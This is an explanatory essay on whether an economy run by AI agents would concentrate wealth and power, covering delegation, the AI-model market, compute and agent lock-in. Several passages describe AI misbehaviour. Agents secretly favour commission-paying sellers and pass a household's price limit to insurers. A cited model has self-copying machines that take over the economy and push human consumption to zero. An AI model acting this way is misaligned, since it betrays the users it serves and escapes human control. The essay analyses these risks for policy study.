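# Whether an economy run by AI agents would resist oligarchy

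## What an agent economy is and what resisting oligarchy means

In an agent economy, AI agents make most of the day-to-day decisions to buy, sell, hire and invest. No country has one yet, but in 2025 and 2026 companies began to sell agents that shop, book and pay for their users. Economists have started to ask how markets would work if most people and firms relied on such agents. Wealth and political influence might become concentrated in the few companies that build the agents and own the machines they run on. Wealth and influence might also spread, because an agent could give an ordinary household the kind of expert negotiating help that mostly large companies can afford now.

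### Agents, principals and delegation

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts in the world, for example by sending messages, buying things, signing contracts or running software. A system that collects home insurance quotes, haggles and pays for a policy is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains home insurance is not. The person or organisation an agent acts for is its principal. Delegation means that the principal hands a decision to the agent, within whatever limits the principal sets.

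Suppose a household tells its AI agent to renew the home insurance for less than $1,500 a year. The insurer's agent is instructed to win customers but avoid houses that flood. The two agents trade offers and settle on a premium and an excess (the part of a claim that the household pays). The contract is binding, though perhaps no person has read it.

The household's instruction left nearly everything open, including whether it would accept a higher excess for a lower premium and whether it cares how fast the insurer pays claims. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare this with what economists call an incomplete contract. Nobody can write down what they would want in every case, so the agent has to fill the gaps. A human broker does this too, but how an AI agent does it depends on how a developer trained the model and on instructions that the provider adds out of the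 user's sight. Hadfield and Koh stress that the training methods leave the system's goals opaque. A household that delegates therefore hands some control to the developer and the provider, whether or not they mean to use it.

Delegation also comes in degrees. OpenAI's payment service for agents requires a security check for every purchase, according to *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Walmart plans to have customers approve each purchase by default but let them allow an agent to spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200, according to *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026). OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, follow built-in rules on when to act alone and when to ask, and users can add their own rules (Bonifacic, *Dots are OpenAI's new personal agents*, 2026). For the insurance, a user could tell the agent to "show me three quotes" or, more loosely, to "renew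 every year unless the price jumps". A full agent economy needs the looser kind of instruction to be normal.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) use a related term, "sandbox economy", for linked digital markets in which agents transact with one another. They classify these economies by origin (designed or unplanned) and by permeability, meaning how freely the sandbox economy and the human economy affect each other. They expect an unplanned and highly permeable one unless somebody intervenes. In practice, agents would be taking part in the existing economy, where the household's money and house are at stake.

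### Where control can sit

The insurance purchase depends on at least five layers, and a different party may control each of them.

- Compute: the chips and data centres on which developers train and run models.
- Models: the trained systems that do the reasoning for both agents.
- Agents: the products built on top of models, which hold the household's preferences, passwords and payment details.
- Marketplaces: the comparison site or shop where buyers' agents meet sellers' agents.
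- Ownership: the shareholders of the insurer, and of every other firm that puts agents to work, who collect the profits.

Power can be dispersed at one layer of an economy, such as AI models, and concentrated at another, such as the agents built on them. Von Thun argues in *AI agents could make Big Tech bigger* that models are becoming interchangeable for most tasks, while an agent that knows a user's habits and works through their bank, calendar and email is much harder to leave. If he is right, a household could choose among a dozen equally good models and still be stuck with one agent. Von Thun, who directs the Open Markets Institute Europe and argues for stricter competition policy, fears that this lock-in could concentrate the market for agents, but he grants that the market is still competitive.

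Whoever controls one layer can also overrule choices made in another. In September 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's personal agent, from shopping on its site, citing security, privacy and transparency (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*). The block applied at once to the millions of people who had chosen Muse. By late November the two companies were negotiating, with no deal in sight. According to *Amazon dan Meta Bahas Pencabutan Blokir Muse* (2026), they disagreed over how Muse would present search results and what would happen to advertising, which brings in nearly a tenth of Amazon's annual revenue.

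Ownership is the easiest layer to miss. An economy could have a thousand insurers in fierce competition and fifty providers of personal agents, while one family held a controlling stake in most of the insurers. A household shopping for insurance might have plenty of choice, at least until the family used its stakes to weaken the competition, but the profits would go to the same few people either way. Evidence that one market is competitive therefore doesn't rule out concentration at another layer.

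### How far delegation had gone by late 2026

By late 2026 at least six large companies offered personal agents: Meta (Muse), OpenAI (dots), Anthropic (Duet), SpaceX (Grok Bot), Google (Gemini Spark) and Microsoft (Copilot). Muse passed 10 million downloads within about two months, and OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* announced on 2 December that Plus subscribers worldwide could use dots. Actual buying lagged behind. *Can an AI shopping assistant make Santa's job easier?* (2026) reports that 8% of shoppers in the US (Salesforce) and 39% in China (Global Payments) use agents for purchases, though figures from different companies' reports are only roughly comparable. When Reuters journalists gave Muse $200 to buy five presents in November, it bought all five, asking for approval before paying, but hit a dead end eleven times. DoorDash and Uber reported relatively few orders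 from agents, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop for you*. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one function, up from 27% a year earlier, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%. Agents had still reached that stage in few parts of each business. Even in IT, the leading function, only 12% of all respondents were scaling them, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

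### Oligarchy and its neighbours

"Oligarchy" is Greek for rule by the few, and political theorists have disagreed about which few. Karnowski and Szufel (2025) trace the main positions in *Ukrainian-style oligarchic economies*. Aristotle meant government by the wealthy minority, as opposed to democracy, which he took to be rule by the poor majority. Robert Michels, writing in the early twentieth century, did not define oligarchy by wealth. His "iron law of oligarchy" holds that even an organisation founded on democratic principles ends up under a small leadership group that has taken control of its decisions. In 2011, Jeffrey Winters returned to a definition based on wealth. He argued that elites in general may draw power from office, status or arms, but oligarchs draw theirs from wealth and from using it strategically to influence policy. He also denied that democracy drives oligarchs out,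 arguing that oligarchy and democracy often fuse.

For an agent economy, the most useful definition of oligarchy slightly broadens Winters's: rule or decisive influence by a few people whose political power rests on concentrated wealth or control of key resources. The broader definition covers a founder who owns a modest part of a company but can control the agents of a hundred million households through special voting shares. Michels is still useful for explaining how oligarchy forms. If households formed a cooperative to run their own agents, only a handful of people would understand the system, and the members would find them hard to replace.

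A country can be very unequal without being an oligarchy, provided that the rich do not use their money to get the laws they want. A billionaire who has never funded a party or contacted a minister, but could start tomorrow, is harder to classify. Such unused wealth is probably best counted as a risk of oligarchy rather than oligarchy itself, as long as parliament could still pass a tax that the billionaire would hate.

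Monopoly and oligarchy can each exist without the other. A town's only water company is a monopoly, but its managers aren't oligarchs if a regulator sets its prices and they have no political influence. Ukraine is harder to classify. At the beginning of 2021, according to figures that Karnowski and Szufel cite, its oligarchs owned 36 of the 100 largest private enterprises but only 12% of all company assets, and their firms had 9% of revenues and 4% of employment. Those shares of the whole economy look modest, but the oligarchs owned more than half of some industries, including iron ore mining, electricity distribution and television, which other businesses and politicians cannot do without. An average across an entire agent economy could hide the same pattern.

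Whether a country is a dictatorship or an oligarchy depends on who could remove whom. A president might give the country's data centres, a key resource, to five rich friends who have access to ministers. If the president can easily take the data centres back, the friends hold power only with the president's permission, and the country is a dictatorship. If the friends could bring the president down, it is an oligarchy.

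### Three tests of robustness

Saying that an economy "resists" oligarchy could mean several things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind. An economy is robust against oligarchy, in the sense used from here on, if it passes all of these tests:

- The dispersal test: if power starts out dispersed, it stays dispersed.
- The shrinkage test: if power starts out concentrated, the concentration shrinks over time.
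- The reversal test: the public can still undo a concentration by lawful means.

An economy can pass the dispersal test and fail the shrinkage test under the same rules. Suppose that a fifth of households reconsider their agent provider each year, and that insurers design their systems for the biggest provider first, which makes a dominant provider more attractive. If the leading provider serves 30% of households and only 15% of those who reconsider pick it, its share after a year falls to 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 15 = 27%. If it serves 70% and 85% of those who reconsider pick it, its share rises to 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 85 = 73%. The numbers are invented, but the pattern is common wherever size attracts customers. Whether such a market stays dispersed or concentrated depends on how it starts, so an argument that today's rival agents will keep each other in check gives little reason to expect the same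 in a layer where one firm is already far ahead.

The shrinkage test also needs a time limit. Karnowski and Szufel draw on work by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who argued that oligarchic societies can prosper at first and then stagnate because the established owners keep newcomers out. If the decline takes three generations, it will do little to help the people living under the oligarchy in the meantime.

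Ukraine again shows that passing a law is too weak a standard for the reversal test, which must require concentration to fall afterwards. Its 2021 anti-oligarch law counted a person as an oligarch if they met at least three of four conditions: taking part in public life, having significant influence on the media, owning or controlling a local monopoly, and holding confirmed financial assets of more than $83 million. Anyone who qualified could no longer fund political parties or bid for valuable state assets in privatisations, and had to file the same declarations as public officials. Karnowski and Szufel cite researchers who found that, once the law had passed, oligarchs were already looking for ways around it.

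Heavy delegation can still pass the reversal test. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people who delegate a great deal may still keep effective decision rights, the option to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the whole arrangement. In the insurance example, the household can overrule its agent or switch to another, and voters can change the rules for all such agents. The danger is that people formally keep these powers after they have stopped working.

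### Compared with what

The three tests apply to an agent economy by itself. Claims that agents would make oligarchy more or less likely also need a baseline. The two natural baselines are today's economy and an economy with equally capable AI in which people still make the decisions. In the second, AI drafts, calculates and advises, but a person makes choices such as which insurer to use.

The choice of baseline can reverse the answer. Suppose the five largest owners hold 40% of economic power today, on some agreed measure. With capable AI and human decisions, they would hold 60%, because AI would make their data centres much more valuable. In the agent economy they would hold 50%, because agents would constantly shop around and reduce the owners' margins. The agent economy would then be more concentrated than today's but less concentrated than the one with human decisions, so a government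 that restricted delegation to fight oligarchy would increase concentration. If the figures were instead 40% today, 45% with human decisions and 60% with agents, delegation would cause most of the increase.

Theory does not determine which set of figures is more accurate. Hadfield and Koh note that agents that search more easily or have better information could increase competition between sellers. They also warn that agents with a systematic bias towards certain marketplaces could stop prices from reflecting what people want.

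Today's economy is the right baseline for deciding whether to worry about an agent economy. An economy in which humans make the decisions is the right baseline for judging whether limits on delegation would help, though it may be hard to sustain. Tomašev and colleagues observe that AI systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, which often rules out human oversight in real time. An insurer that waited for a clerk to approve each quote would lose business to one that did not.

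### Who would hold the power

Power in an agent economy could become concentrated in the hands of a few human owners, a state, or the AI systems themselves. Only rule by a few owners would be oligarchy in the strict sense. A state that ran the agents its citizens depended on would be closer to a dictatorship if they couldn't vote it out. AI systems could end up with power without any human gaining it, through gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI replaces the people the economy, state and culture used to depend on.

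In an extreme model by Ely and Szentes, which Hadfield and Koh describe, an economy escapes human control without making any human an oligarch. AI in the model can produce either goods for people or copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves at a faster rate than one for one, and the market cannot perfectly tell them from well-functioning machines. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants take over, all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. This result depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can reliably identify the mutants.

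A remedy for one of these cases can make another worse. If a government seized the data centres to end their owners' control, the state would hold the same power. Better alignment, meaning agents that reliably do what their principals want, would make a takeover by AI systems less likely. But it would also strengthen the richest principals, whose agents would carry out orders that human staff might leak or refuse.

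## Whether the market for AI models tends to monopoly

If one company supplied the model behind both the household's agent and the insurer's, it could raise its price to both, and neither could switch to another supplier. Economists call this market power, the ability to hold prices above the competitive level, or quality below it, without losing customers. Some economists and lawyers think the technology itself makes the market for AI models tend towards a single seller, however fiercely companies compete today. Others think rivals can copy a leading model too cheaply for any lead to last.

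### The natural-monopoly argument

A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two or more could. Water supply is the usual example, since a second set of pipes under the same street doubles the digging without bringing anyone more water. The formal condition is called subadditivity. If C(Q) is the cost of producing a quantity Q, then one firm is cheaper than two when

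C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2)

however the two would divide the output.

Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, each answer costs one cent, and customers want 100 billion answers over the model's life. A single firm would spend $1 billion on training and $1 billion on answers, or two cents per answer. Two firms that split the customers equally would spend $1.5 billion each, or three cents per answer, because each has to train its own model. A single firm could therefore make a profit charging 2.5 cents, while the two firms would each have to charge three cents to break even.

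In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that large general-purpose AI models fit this pattern. By the estimate they cite, OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4, while each answer cost very little. The same model could plan a holiday and check computer code, which made it hard for a rival to survive by specialising. Early firms had also secured chips, data and engineers that a newcomer would struggle to get. They concluded that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, though they expected intense competition among slightly less capable models.

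The other half of the argument is that people who use a model produce conversations, which the company can use as training data. Better data makes a better model, which attracts more users, and a small early lead grows until nobody can catch up. The legal scholar Tejas Narechania described this loop in 2022. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argued in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* that governments should regulate the industry before its leaders become entrenched.

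The AI market could still end up with one or a few dominant firms, despite today's fierce competition. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that many online platform markets also began with rapid entry and years of losses, followed by a shake-out that left one or a few firms earning monopoly profits. Spending on compute for frontier AI systems (the most capable of their day) had been growing about threefold a year, and as the cost of entry rises, a market of a given size has room for fewer firms. But the market is growing too, and Korinek and Vipra do not claim to know whether it or the cost of entry will grow faster.

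### Measuring concentration

Competition authorities usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000. Four equal firms score 4 × 25², or 2,500. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so a market with one firm at 70% and three at 10% each scores 5,200.

The 2023 US Merger Guidelines classify a market as highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. ION Analytics reported at the time that this threshold could lead to more challenges to mergers that reduce six equal firms to five. Six equal firms score 1,667, and a merger between two of them raises the score to 2,222. The second Trump administration kept the guidelines, according to The Global Legal Post, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) still treats them as current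 in the third quarter of 2026.

The generative AI market was far above the line at the end of 2023. According to Korinek and Vipra, OpenAI took 39% of spending, Microsoft 30% and Google 7%. Those three shares alone contribute 2,470 points. Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, however, and counting the two companies as one seller raises the figure to 4,810. But the index measures only current market shares, so it is a poor guide to how easily new companies could enter. By November 2024, sixteen developers had models that beat the original GPT-4.

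### The case for cheap imitation

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject both halves of the argument. They first compare the fixed cost of training with demand. Outsiders guess that training GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. Goldstein and Salib estimate that answering ChatGPT's users costs perhaps $5 billion, and they cite a forecast that OpenAI would take in more than $13 billion in 2025. Compared with these sums, the cost of training doesn't look like much of a barrier.

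The earlier example shows why the ratio matters. If customers wanted two trillion answers instead of 100 billion, one firm would spend $21 billion and two firms $22 billion. One firm is still cheaper, so this is a natural monopoly on the strict definition, and the essay's title slightly overstates the case. But a saving of less than 5% won't keep out a rival whose model is a bit better, or just different. Goldstein and Salib note that some users prefer the manner of Anthropic's Claude to ChatGPT's, and that customers may keep paying for both.

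The cost of training a model to match an existing one also falls quickly. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, that this cost halves about every eight months. At that rate, an entrant could match a model that cost the leader $1 billion for $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years. Goldstein and Salib argue that if the cost of laying railway track had fallen like that in the nineteenth century, the first company on a route would soon have faced a competitor.

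Diminishing returns to compute also help imitators. Performance follows a power law in compute, so each doubling of compute multiplies performance by the same modest factor. If the exponent were 0.1 (a number chosen for illustration), doubling performance would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as much compute. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach 79% of the leader's performance, and one with a hundredth would reach 63%.

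The result is fast-following, which means matching the best model some months later at a fraction of its cost. Goldstein and Salib estimate that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run, lag the best models by about six months. Their main example is V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained for just over $5 million and which clearly outperformed GPT-4. Critics object that this sum excludes the research that made such a cheap training run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that GPT-4's published cost also excludes OpenAI's research, and that anyone can now repeat what DeepSeek did.

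They think it is out of date to argue that more users give a developer the data to build better models. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. The most important method is now reinforcement learning, in which a model repeatedly attempts hard problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct answers. Progress depends on engineers who can build good problems and virtual environments, and customers' chats contribute almost nothing. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when ChatGPT began to flatter people.

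This part of the reply is convincing. Korinek and Vipra had already noted that user data is not the main source of better models, and they cite work by the economist Joshua Gans showing that lagging firms can even benefit if the returns to extra data fall quickly enough. Goldstein and Salib allow that the feedback loop from user data could return for work such as an electrician's, where a model might have to learn by watching people on the job. Separately, an agent's knowledge of its own user can make it harder for that user to switch, without improving the model for anyone else.

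### Where the cost argument is weaker

If the cost of matching a training run halves every eight months, imitation is cheap after two years, but matching a $1 billion run after six months would still cost about $595 million. DeepSeek's V3 also came later than Goldstein and Salib suggest when they put it "just a year" after GPT-4. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and DeepSeek published its V3 paper in late 2024, about 21 months later. At the halving rate, a $100 million run would by then have cost about $16 million, so DeepSeek beat the trend by a factor of three. Its engineering team was unusually good, so its result may not be a safe guide to what the next follower can do.

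If spending on the largest training runs keeps tripling each year, however, the leader that spends $1 billion today will spend $9 billion in two years. The entrant's $125 million will then buy a model that is two years behind the frontier. Because imitation is getting cheaper while leading is getting more expensive, the likely result is many cheap suppliers behind very few leaders, which is close to what Vipra and Korinek predicted in 2023.

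Goldstein and Salib use the switch to reinforcement learning to dismiss the data loop, but their evidence for the cost trends describes the older way of training. The power-law paper they cite dates from 2020 and the halving estimate from March 2024. They would need newer evidence that the cost trends continued after the switch.

Fast-following could reduce the number of firms at the frontier. If followers arrive after six months, a firm that spent $1 billion on training must earn about $167 million a month above its running costs to recover the money before then. If they arrive after one month, it must earn the full $1 billion in that month, and fewer firms would take the risk. Goldstein and Salib accept that leaders need some market power. They draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who argue that innovation peaks when firms face real competition but can still profit from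 what they invent. Roughly four leaders, with followers close behind, might be near that point.

### Entry and prices since 2024

The record so far mostly favours Goldstein and Salib. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI have all had a plausible claim to the best model at some point in the past few years. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 9 developers of language models in January 2024 and 47 in April 2026. The number of developers whose models give the best performance at their price rose from two to eight in about three years, and a place in that group usually lasts only a few months. Adjusted for quality, the price of using language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, halving about once a year.

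These figures are good evidence that buyers have a choice, but weaker evidence about how many developers can compete for the lead, because the OECD's group includes cheap models that offer good value as well as the strongest ones. Eight developers can be in that group even if only three or four could build the best model.

Falling prices for AI models do not guarantee that agents will be cheap to run. Providers charge by the token, a short fragment of text, and the OECD warns that agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do. If the price per token falls by 80% but an agent uses twenty times as many tokens, the bill quadruples.

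Much of the price pressure comes from companies that give their models away because it serves their own interests. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta earned its money from advertising and had started late on language models, so free distribution was the only way for its first Llama model to matter. A company in that position might stop giving models away once it caught up. Fast-following through open weights therefore depends on a steady supply of capable firms that need to give their models away to get attention.

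### Chips, clouds and vertical integration

Goldstein and Salib limit their argument to models and agree that the markets for chips and cloud computing look more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate from February 2024 that Nvidia controlled 98% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the chips most developers use to train AI. That share alone gives an HHI of about 9,600. Three cloud providers had 74% of the world market in 2023, according to the OECD. Further up the supply chain, Narechania and Sitaraman report that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes the machines needed to print the smallest chips.

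Open-weight models don't solve this, as Narechania and Sitaraman stress, because anyone who downloads one still needs chips to run it. A household could use a free model for its insurance agent and still pay whatever the cloud company charges, either directly or through the provider.

A cloud company that also sells its own model can use the price of compute to take customers from rival developers. For example, a unit of compute might cost the cloud company $3 to provide, and turning it into a finished AI service might cost any firm another $2. If the cloud company charges rivals $8 for the compute, their service costs them $10. It can then sell its own service, which costs it $5, for $9. The rivals would lose every customer even if their models were just as good and their businesses just as well run. A study of the model market alone might miss the compute pricing and find only that customers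 preferred the cheaper product.

Integration can also help customers. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's own AI chips brought a new competitor into Nvidia's market. Korinek and Vipra add that a firm that owns several stages of production may charge a single mark-up, whereas separate firms would each add their own. The effect of integration therefore has to be studied case by case and can't be inferred from competition between models.

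In reinforcement learning, developers replace human data with simulated environments and machine-generated examples, which take more compute to produce, as Vipra and Korinek noted in 2023. This shift weakened the data loop but made developers more dependent on the layers where competition is weakest. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026.

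### When a few months' delay means losing

An old model is good enough for most purchases. A household comparing insurance quotes loses little if its agent runs on a model six months behind the best. In a contest, though, an agent needs to be better than its opponent.

The economics writer Noah Smith argues in Noahpinion's *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* that competition can force rivals to buy the best AI models. If attackers use a very strong model to break into a bank, the bank needs one at least as good to keep them out, so both sides pay the leading developers instead of settling for a cheaper model. Smith expects the same in trading, litigation, fraud prevention and competitive advertising.

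For a bank with $10 billion at risk, a model that cut the chance of a ruinous break-in by one percentage point more than the next-best model would be worth up to $100 million extra, even if the next-best model were free or better than anything on sale a year before. Goldstein and Salib argue that leaders can charge monopoly prices only for things that no open-weight model can do yet. In most trades imitators keep reducing the number of such things, but beating an opponent who has the previous generation of model always remains one of them.

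This is a gap in the case for fast-following, though its size is hard to estimate. If two developers are level at the top, the bank can use the competition between them to get better terms. Some defensive work also lasts, because a repaired flaw stays repaired whichever model the attackers use next. Smith himself thinks that followers could still catch up and drive down margins if progress slows. Much depends on what share of an agent economy consists of contests, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

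### Restricted release and automated research

Fast-following also works best when leaders sell what they build. In the spring of 2026 Anthropic held back the general release of Mythos, a new model it considered too good at hacking, and gave selected companies access so they could find and fix weaknesses first. Smith reported that OpenAI was expected to do something similar with its next model. There are good safety reasons for restricting access in this way, though some sceptics doubted that Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed. The OECD cites the Mythos release as an example of early partnerships that can give large incumbents an undue advantage.

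Withholding a model also hides part of the leader's lead. If a developer keeps a model to itself and its partners for six months, and an open-weight model matches it six months after general release, the real lag is a year. During the first six months, the partners have a tool that their competitors cannot buy. Withholding also affects followers, some of which train their own models on the answers of stronger ones and can't do so with a model they can't access.

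The most serious threat to fast-following is AI that speeds up AI research. Korinek and Vipra call this an intelligence feedback loop. A developer with better internal models writes and tests its next model faster, then uses that improved model to develop the one after. Google said in 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of its new code. Writing code is only part of research, but the loop can begin before research is fully automated if the leader gains more speed from its tools than its rivals gain from theirs.

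If the leader is six months ahead and its private tools let it make eighteen months' worth of progress a year while its followers make twelve, its lead grows to twelve months after one year and eighteen after two. Even as falling training costs let the followers copy each old model more cheaply, they would still drop further behind.

Several things could break the loop. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, and Korinek and Vipra's argument depends on this difficulty not rising too fast. Engineers change jobs and take what they know with them. And if the leader sells its best model promptly, rivals can use it for their own research and speed up almost as much. Rivals lose that benefit if the leader withholds the model, so restricted release and automated research are more worrying together than either would be alone. Korinek and Vipra suggest giving outsiders swift access to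 the leaders' best tools, but with a model like Mythos, that would give outsiders the hacking ability that Anthropic was trying to contain.

The loop also affects when governments should act. Goldstein and Salib recommend doing nothing about market power for now. They particularly oppose regulating AI like a utility, with one approved supplier whose prices and quality the state controls, because nobody can predict which lines of research will succeed. Narechania and Sitaraman want rules early, including duties to serve all customers on equal terms and publicly provided alternatives, because waiting gives companies time to entrench themselves. If imitation keeps working, waiting means a few months of high prices at a time, but if automated research ends imitation, market concentration may become permanent before governments act.

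### Thin margins and great power

Even if Goldstein and Salib are right about everything, their conclusion covers AI companies' profits and not necessarily their power. In their scenario for 2045, economic growth of 10% a year has raised the world's annual output from $110 trillion to $672 trillion. Four AI companies have automated about 6% of the economy, and each takes in $10 trillion a year. Competition holds their profit margins to around 1%, like those of US grocery stores, so each earns $100 billion, and together they earn about 0.06% of world output. Investors in AI have done badly, the gains have gone to everyone else, and wealth may be more equal than it is today. Goldstein and Salib still describe the four companies as "immensely powerful".

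If the four made up the whole market and were equal in size, the HHI would be 2,500, well above the US threshold for a highly concentrated market. If small followers took a fifth of the market, the HHI would fall to a little over 1,600, below the threshold, but the four companies would still run the systems behind a large part of the world's work.

The scenario also depends on nobody else collecting the profits, and Goldstein and Salib concede that a company with market power elsewhere in the supply chain could. If a dominant chipmaker kept 30% of the four companies' revenue as profit, it would make $12 trillion a year, thirty times their combined profit. Even fierce competition between model developers would not prevent this, because they would all be bidding for the same chips.

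The argument from competition therefore gives some support to the dispersal and shrinkage tests, but only for models, and only while followers can keep up. It is a much weaker argument against oligarchy, which can rest on control of a key resource as well as on wealth. Thin margins limit how rich the owners of AI companies become but do little to limit what they control. A company with $10 trillion in revenue and a 1% margin still decides how to spend $9.9 trillion a year on chips, electricity and staff, and many suppliers, towns and ministers would want to stay on good terms with it.

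## Who controls the personal agent

However cheap models become, the company that provides a household's agent decides which sellers the agent contacts and how it ranks their offers. Online shops and comparison sites make many of those choices today, and sellers pay them for prominent placement. Personal agents could end the sale of placement by searching everywhere at once. But the companies that provide the agents could also take over that business, and a household might find them harder to leave than any shop.

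### How agents could weaken the platforms

Platforms such as Amazon and Expedia make money partly because searching and switching take up people's time. Writing to forty hotels would take a traveller all evening, so she uses a booking site instead. Hotels have to list on the site because travellers look there, and the site charges them commission. An agent could write to all forty hotels for every trip, using a few cents' worth of compute each time. Once enough travellers book this way, hotels can stop paying the site commission.

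Suppose the traveller values the evening she would spend searching at $30, and the site's reviews and refund guarantee at $5. The site can then take up to $35 per booking, because below that limit she would not search for herself even if a hotel gave her the whole commission as a discount. If an agent can search for 50 cents, the limit falls to $5.50. The site survives, but it can charge for little more than its reviews and guarantee.

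Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, build on the economist Ronald Coase's idea that transaction costs (the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms and enforcing them) shape how firms and markets are organised. They expect agents to reduce these costs dramatically, resist advertising that carries no information, and stop people buying phone contracts that don't suit their usage. One of the five economists, Andrey Fradkin, was working for Amazon at the time, though they write frankly about how platforms could steer their customers.

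Many economists similarly predicted that the internet would eliminate price differences between sellers, but the differences persisted. Shahidi and colleagues suggest that as people became more productive, their time became more valuable, so they still had reason to limit their searching. Agents would remove that obstacle, but products would still differ, and sellers could still hide the real price behind fees and options. Sellers might also charge agents for searching. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, already lets site owners charge automated visitors for each page. If forty insurers charged 25 cents per quote, a full search would cost $10, and comparison sites would regain part of their advantage.

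The argument also assumes that an agent choosing among forty offers picks the best one. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested this in Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. Customers' agents searched for businesses such as restaurants, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents and chose among their offers. In experiments with 100 customers and 300 businesses, the best models came close to the ideal result when the search step worked perfectly, but did worse under realistic conditions. Every model strongly favoured the first offer it received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as advantageous as a better offer.

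If real agents behaved like this, businesses would spend money on faster replies instead of better products, and whoever controlled the order in which offers arrived could sell the first spot. But the customers and businesses were synthetic, and models have improved a great deal since 2025. A provider could probably reduce the bias by having its agent collect all the offers first and shuffle them, though whether it would do so depends on how it makes money.

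### How the agent could become the new gateway

Von Thun argues that lock-in could turn the personal agent into a gateway, a service that users and sellers must go through to reach each other. The provider of a dominant agent could then charge sellers high commissions, impose unfair terms and collect their commercial data, as today's largest platforms do.

The agent's memory of its user is one source of lock-in. Suppose an agent saves a household $300 a year, and an equally good rival would save only $200 in the first year because it has not yet learned the household's habits. The current provider can make its service up to $100 worse before the household would gain anything by leaving that year. Agents would make it easy to switch insurers, but switching agents would still cost the household money, and a provider has little reason to build an agent that helps its customers leave.

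Bundling adds to the advantage of the large technology companies. Von Thun points out that Gemini comes with Android and Google's search engine, Muse with WhatsApp and Instagram, and Copilot with Office. Someone who already has one of these agents on their phone must find a rival, install it, and connect their bank and email before they can tell whether it is better. Shahidi and colleagues expect that some companies will give agents away to sell phones, deliveries or advertising. A start-up that sells only an agent can't recover its costs that way.

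Memory is probably the weaker part of this argument. A new agent that could read five years of emails, bank statements and orders might need only an afternoon to learn most of what the old one had gathered, which no human assistant could do. People can also use two agents at once. But switching agents and using two both depend on access to the user's accounts, so a company that controls the email service, the phone or the shop can do more to keep customers than one that only remembers their tastes.

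Shahidi and colleagues distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which users take from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its visitors as a bowling alley lends shoes. A shop's own agent can work faster and see stock data that outsiders can't, but it may steer customers towards whatever the shop wants to sell and ignore cheaper offers elsewhere. Even people who bring their own agent will mostly depend on a company that may have interests of its own, because few will build their own models.

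### A hidden commission

Suppose the household that wants home insurance for less than $1,500 a year gets two quotes for identical cover. Insurer A charges $1,300 and pays the agent's provider nothing. Insurer B charges $1,380 and pays the provider a commission of $120. An agent that considers only the household's interest picks A.

If the provider has built the agent to count a dollar of commission as equal to a dollar saved by the household, the agent treats B's quote as $1,380 − $120 = $1,260 and picks B. The household pays $80 more than it needed to, and the provider earns $120. The two offers would tie if commission had two-thirds of the weight of the household's savings. At any weight above that, the agent would pick the worse offer for the household, even if the provider had built it to value the household's savings more than commission.

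The household would be unlikely to notice, since the policy is sound and costs $120 less than the household's limit. Insurer A would notice its lost sales, and might start paying commission too and raise its price to cover it. If ten million households each bought one such policy a year, the provider would collect $1.2 billion a year in commission, which would amount to the platform fee that agents were supposed to abolish.

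Sally Hubbard raises the same worry about airline tickets in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, and adds that an agent may have better information than the seller about what a customer would pay. In the insurance case, a provider that passed on the household's $1,500 limit could help an insurer charge $1,490. That would cost the household $190, more than twice the commission. Hubbard treats this as a separate problem from alignment. An agent built to earn commission can do exactly what its developer intended and still work against its user.

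Independence from the big platforms doesn't remove the conflict. In January 2026 OpenAI announced plans to show advertisements in ChatGPT. In November two Californians sued Perplexity, a start-up whose Comet browser has a shopping assistant. They allege that Comet kept sending the company the full addresses of pages they visited after they had switched off access to their browsing history. The complaint does not establish that Perplexity used the data for profiles or advertising, according to IBTimes UK's *Perplexity Sued for Allegedly Tracking Users' Website Visits*.

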